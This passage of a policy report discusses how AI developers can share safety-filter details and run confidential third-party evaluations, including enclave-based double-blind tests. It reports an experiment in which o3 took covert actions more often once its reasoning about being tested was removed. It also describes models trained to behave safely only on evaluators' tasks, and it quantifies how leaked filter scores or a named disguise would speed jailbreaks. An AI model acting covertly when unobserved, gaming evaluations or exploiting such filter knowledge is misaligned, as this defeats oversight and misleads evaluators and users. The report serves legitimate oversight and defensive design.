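Designs are also trade secrets. An evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. An evaluator can even estimate a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words.

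*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks of outside access, including stolen weights, stolen passwords and access that outlasts the evaluation. Its example of accidental exposure is Meta's LLaMA model, whose full weights ended up on a public file-sharing network in 2023 after Meta gave the model to approved researchers.

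Evaluators also have reason to keep their test questions from developers, because the questions may end up in a later model's training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of 31 models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that a developer could deliberately train a model to behave safely only on the evaluator's tasks. The model would then pass the test, but its score wouldn't show how safely it responds to other requests.

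### Does the open-design principle apply to filters?

Security engineers have long distrusted protection that depends on secrecy. Kerckhoffs's principle, from nineteenth-century cryptography, holds that a system should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. A secret design can leak before outsiders have had a chance to find its flaws. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) argues that language models violate the principle unless an organisation builds its own model and fully understands it, a condition few customers could meet.

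Secrecy also makes test results hard to interpret. If readers of SecureBio's DNA-screening test of GPT-6.2 Astra hadn't known about the biology classifiers, they would have credited the model with all the refusals.

Kerckhoffs's principle works for ciphers because the key is short, random and easy to replace. A filter has no such key. It is a statistical classifier that will always miss some harmful requests, and its weights determine which ones. *Can AI Keep a Secret?* (2025) cites a survey in which jailbreaks still got past leading guardrails 15% to 30% of the time, even after vendors had tuned the guardrails against the test sets. It recommends strict rules that make forbidden flows of data impossible. Such rules can still work after they are made public. For example, OpenAI switched its browsing tool to stored web pages, which keeps it from contacting an attacker's site even if the attacker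 knows about the switch. But no simple rule can decide whether a question about viruses is dangerous, so developers still need statistical filters.

Suppose one reworded request in 1,000 gets past a filter, and each blocked attempt has a 1% chance of getting the account closed. An attacker who uses the product has about a 9% chance of finding a way through before losing the account. With a copy of the filter's weights, the same attacker could try 5,000 rewordings on a private computer and have a 99% chance of finding at least one that works. Knowing that the filter exists, or what type of classifier it is, gives no comparable advantage.

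The open-design principle therefore applies well to a filter's existence and general design, but poorly to its weights. Developers can still prepare for leaks by making filters easy to retrain and by letting trusted testers attack them with full knowledge of the design. If a filter blocks attacks only from testers who know nothing about it, a single leak could make its score useless.

### Five details about a filter

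A filter typically gives each request a score and blocks the request if the score reaches a threshold t. Its miss rate and false-alarm rate are

m(t) = P(score < t | harmful request),
f(t) = P(score ≥ t | harmless request).

If the developer raises the filter's threshold t, the filter produces fewer false alarms but misses more harmful requests, even though its weights stay the same. Knowing the threshold alone helps an attacker little, but an attacker who can also see each request's score can make small changes to a request and keep those that lower the score. The scores therefore need more protection than the threshold.

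The table weighs five details by how much they help readers interpret a safety result and how much they help attackers.

| Detail | Value for interpreting a result | Help to an attacker | Widest suitable audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence, and whether the filter was on | Very high, because it separates the filter's blocks from the model's refusals | Very low, because a block notice usually reveals the filter | Public |
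| Coverage | High, because it shows which topics and types of input the filter protects | Low for broad topics, higher for exact gaps | Public in outline, evaluators in full |
| Error rates | High, because they show how much protection the filter adds | Low for averages, high for a particular disguise | Public for averages, evaluators in full |
| Threshold | Moderate, because it can explain a change between versions | Low alone, high when combined with scores | Evaluators |
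| Weights | Low for most claims about a product | Very high | Supervised or sealed access |

Charnock and colleagues sort what a developer might tell evaluators about its safety measures by level of disclosure. At the minimal level, the developer lists the measures, such as filters and refusal training, and the kinds of incident it tracks. Substantial disclosure adds the filters' architecture, performance figures and thresholds. Comprehensive disclosure adds direct access to the classifiers, the data used to train refusals (including adversarial prompts), and internal measures such as limits on employees' access.

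The grades broadly match the table, but Charnock and colleagues mention thresholds at both of the upper levels and don't list coverage as a separate item at any level. An evaluator could therefore receive a filter's miss rate without learning that the filter checks only English text.

Hurel and colleagues adopted the same three access levels but assigned some details differently. They put the system prompt at AL2, while Charnock and colleagues put it at AL1, as part of minimal disclosure. If an agreement specifies only "AL1 access", the two sides could expect different details, so it should list the ones the evaluator will get.

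### Sharing details without publishing them

Developers can let evaluators view thresholds and test filters under supervision. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, access to only the files an evaluator needs, and logs of who opened what. They note that other industries also use on-site reading rooms, escorts and background checks. Brundage and colleagues describe "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but are kept out of their organisation's competitive decisions.

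These measures make copying harder, but a visitor can still remember a filter's weak spot. Time limits also prevent follow-up tests. For example, an evaluator whose account closes after two weeks can't check whether a filter retrained in the third week is better or worse.

Public bodies face similar conditions. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, first had to agree on a framework for secure access. TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that the agency later began testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

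Evaluators can get answers to some questions without seeing the developer's private data. *Auditor in a box* describes an open-source language model that runs inside sealed hardware and carries out commands that both parties have agreed on, using the private data. An evaluator could use a tool like this to check whether the biology filter was on for 500 test requests without reading the developer's logs.

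### Tests inside sealed hardware

The sealed hardware is called a trusted execution environment, or secure enclave. Anthropic says that even the computer's operating system can't read the enclave's memory, and that the usual debugging tools don't work inside it. The enclave can also produce a signed proof of which code it is running.

In August 2026, Google announced a "double-blind" test that used an enclave to hide its model from the evaluators and their prompts from Google. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, explain that one side previously had to give up its secret. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure:

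1. The developer and evaluator agree on a test, and one of them starts the enclave. That party can switch it off but has no other special control.
2. Each asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software and checks it.
3. If their code has to fit together, they can exchange mock versions of the model and the test.
4. The developer uploads the model's weights and code, and the evaluator uploads the prompts and analysis code. Either may hide parts of its code if a checking tool confirms that those parts use only approved functions, which can't send data out.
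5. Each reviews and approves the other's visible code.
6. The enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever parties the two have agreed on.

The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark that no model had processed. Staff at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, graded the answers. Singapore AISI ran a separate set of private prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

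The evaluators still had to trust Google in several ways. They could not inspect all of its code, because some was proprietary. They also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash, and a Google service signed and verified the proof. An enclave should protect its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude, but here the cloud provider had also developed the model. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, cautions that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications but still adds a significant layer of defence.

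Trask and colleagues say the enclave contained the model server and its software libraries, among other things, but they mention no product filters. If no filters were running, a refusal rate from the pilot would describe the model rather than the Gemini app. To test the app, Google would also have to load the app's filters, router and system prompt into the enclave, and the signed proof could then cover them. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes publishing signed results in a public registry. Like proofs of model identity, the registry is meant to let users check whether they have the tested system.

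Hiding the test from the developer can also hide the evaluator's mistakes. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) considers the objection that developers could help evaluators more if they saw the evaluators' methods, and replies that evaluators could get much of that benefit from deeper access or more information. OpenAI diagnosed the memory problem in ARC-AGI-3 because it knew how the official harness worked. Evaluators could avoid similar problems by showing the developer their harness and hiding only the prompts.

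### The "de facto glass-box" proposal

A score alone may not explain a model's behaviour, even if the test was secret. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13.2% of cases. When researchers removed its reasoning about being tested, the rate rose to 24.2%. An ordinary API user could not have run this experiment because it required editing the model's reasoning.

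*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 proposal, describes a "de facto glass-box" design that would let evaluators study a model's internal activity without receiving its weights. The developer loads the model into secure hardware that keeps the weights sealed. Evaluators then use the Evaluation Instrumentation Interface, a standard set of tools that return measurements from inside the model but not its weights. A "governed egress pipeline" limits what leaves the hardware, so that evaluators can't reconstruct the model from many small measurements.

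Controlled release protects large secrets much better than small ones. Copying a model with 744 billion weights, at 8 bits each, would take about 6 trillion bits, while an evaluator who could take out only 100 yes-or-no answers would get at most 100 bits. But the answers to seven well-chosen questions could identify a filter's threshold among 100 possible values. The developer would therefore need to review which questions evaluators ask, as well as how much data they take out.

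The proposal treats the secure hardware as ready for use, but someone still has to build and test the instrumentation interface. The proposal describes three hardware setups that divide trust between the parties differently, and recommends starting with a limited pilot facility.

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tested part of a similar design. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that Pour Demain ran tools inside secure hardware to read the internal activity of a model with about 744 billion weights. McCann-Sayles and Verma's company, Tinfoil, supplied the platform. Encryption made the tools run 33% to 38% slower than on ordinary hardware.

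That figure leaves out most of the slowdown. The tools also prevent the computer from using a shortcut that replays a recorded sequence of operations for each token. In one set of timings, a run took 0.445 seconds with the shortcut and no encryption, and 2.168 seconds with the tools and encryption, almost five times as long. Ordinary testing in secure hardware has far less overhead, 5% to 7% at the same model size according to OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026). Evaluators could use ordinary testing for most prompts and save the internal tools for results they can't explain.

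### One biology filter, three recipients

Product B, from the earlier examples, scores 99% on safety, but its model alone would score 50%. Suppose the developer tested the biology filter on 2,000 harmful requests. The filter missed 8 of 1,600 direct requests (0.5%) and 32 of 400 disguised ones (8%). One disguise, used in 50 of the requests, accounted for 25 of the 32 misses.

| Detail | Public card | Evaluator | Regulator |
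|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | On for the 99% score; the model alone scored 50%; some laboratories are exempt | A version with the filter off | The list of exempt customers |
| Coverage | Broad topics, languages and types of input | The full policy the filter enforces | Internal reports of gaps |
| Error rates | Misses 0.5% of direct and 8% of disguised requests; false-alarm rate | Results for each disguise | Changes in these rates since release |
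| Threshold | Date of the last change | Current and past values | The reason for each change |
| Weights | Not disclosed | Tests in sealed hardware | Inspection when an investigation requires it |

The regulator would also get everything in the evaluator's column. If the model complies with half of the requests that pass the filter, whatever their form, an attacker who uses disguised requests needs an average of 25 tries per harmful answer. Publishing the 8% figure would help attackers little, because most would try disguises anyway. Naming the disguise that gets past the filter most often would cut the average to four tries, so the developer should leave it off the public card until the problem is fixed.

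The evaluator could meanwhile publish a warning that one undisclosed disguise gets past the filter about half the time. Customers would learn that the 99% score overstates the protection against a skilled attacker, and attackers would still have to find the disguise. The evaluator needs the right to publish this warning. Otherwise the developer might redact it, as Anthropic could redact non-public evidence from METR's report, and customers would see only the average score.

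The regulator can compare the public card with the developer's records and demand missing information. But TNW has reported that the EU's AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36, so it probably can't repeat every developer's tests. Confidential oversight also does little to help customers. Cato Institute (2026) criticises the White House's approach to AI testing, arguing that a secret process can't build public trust. A laboratory needs to know how the model behaves without product B's filter before it decides whether to apply for an exemption.
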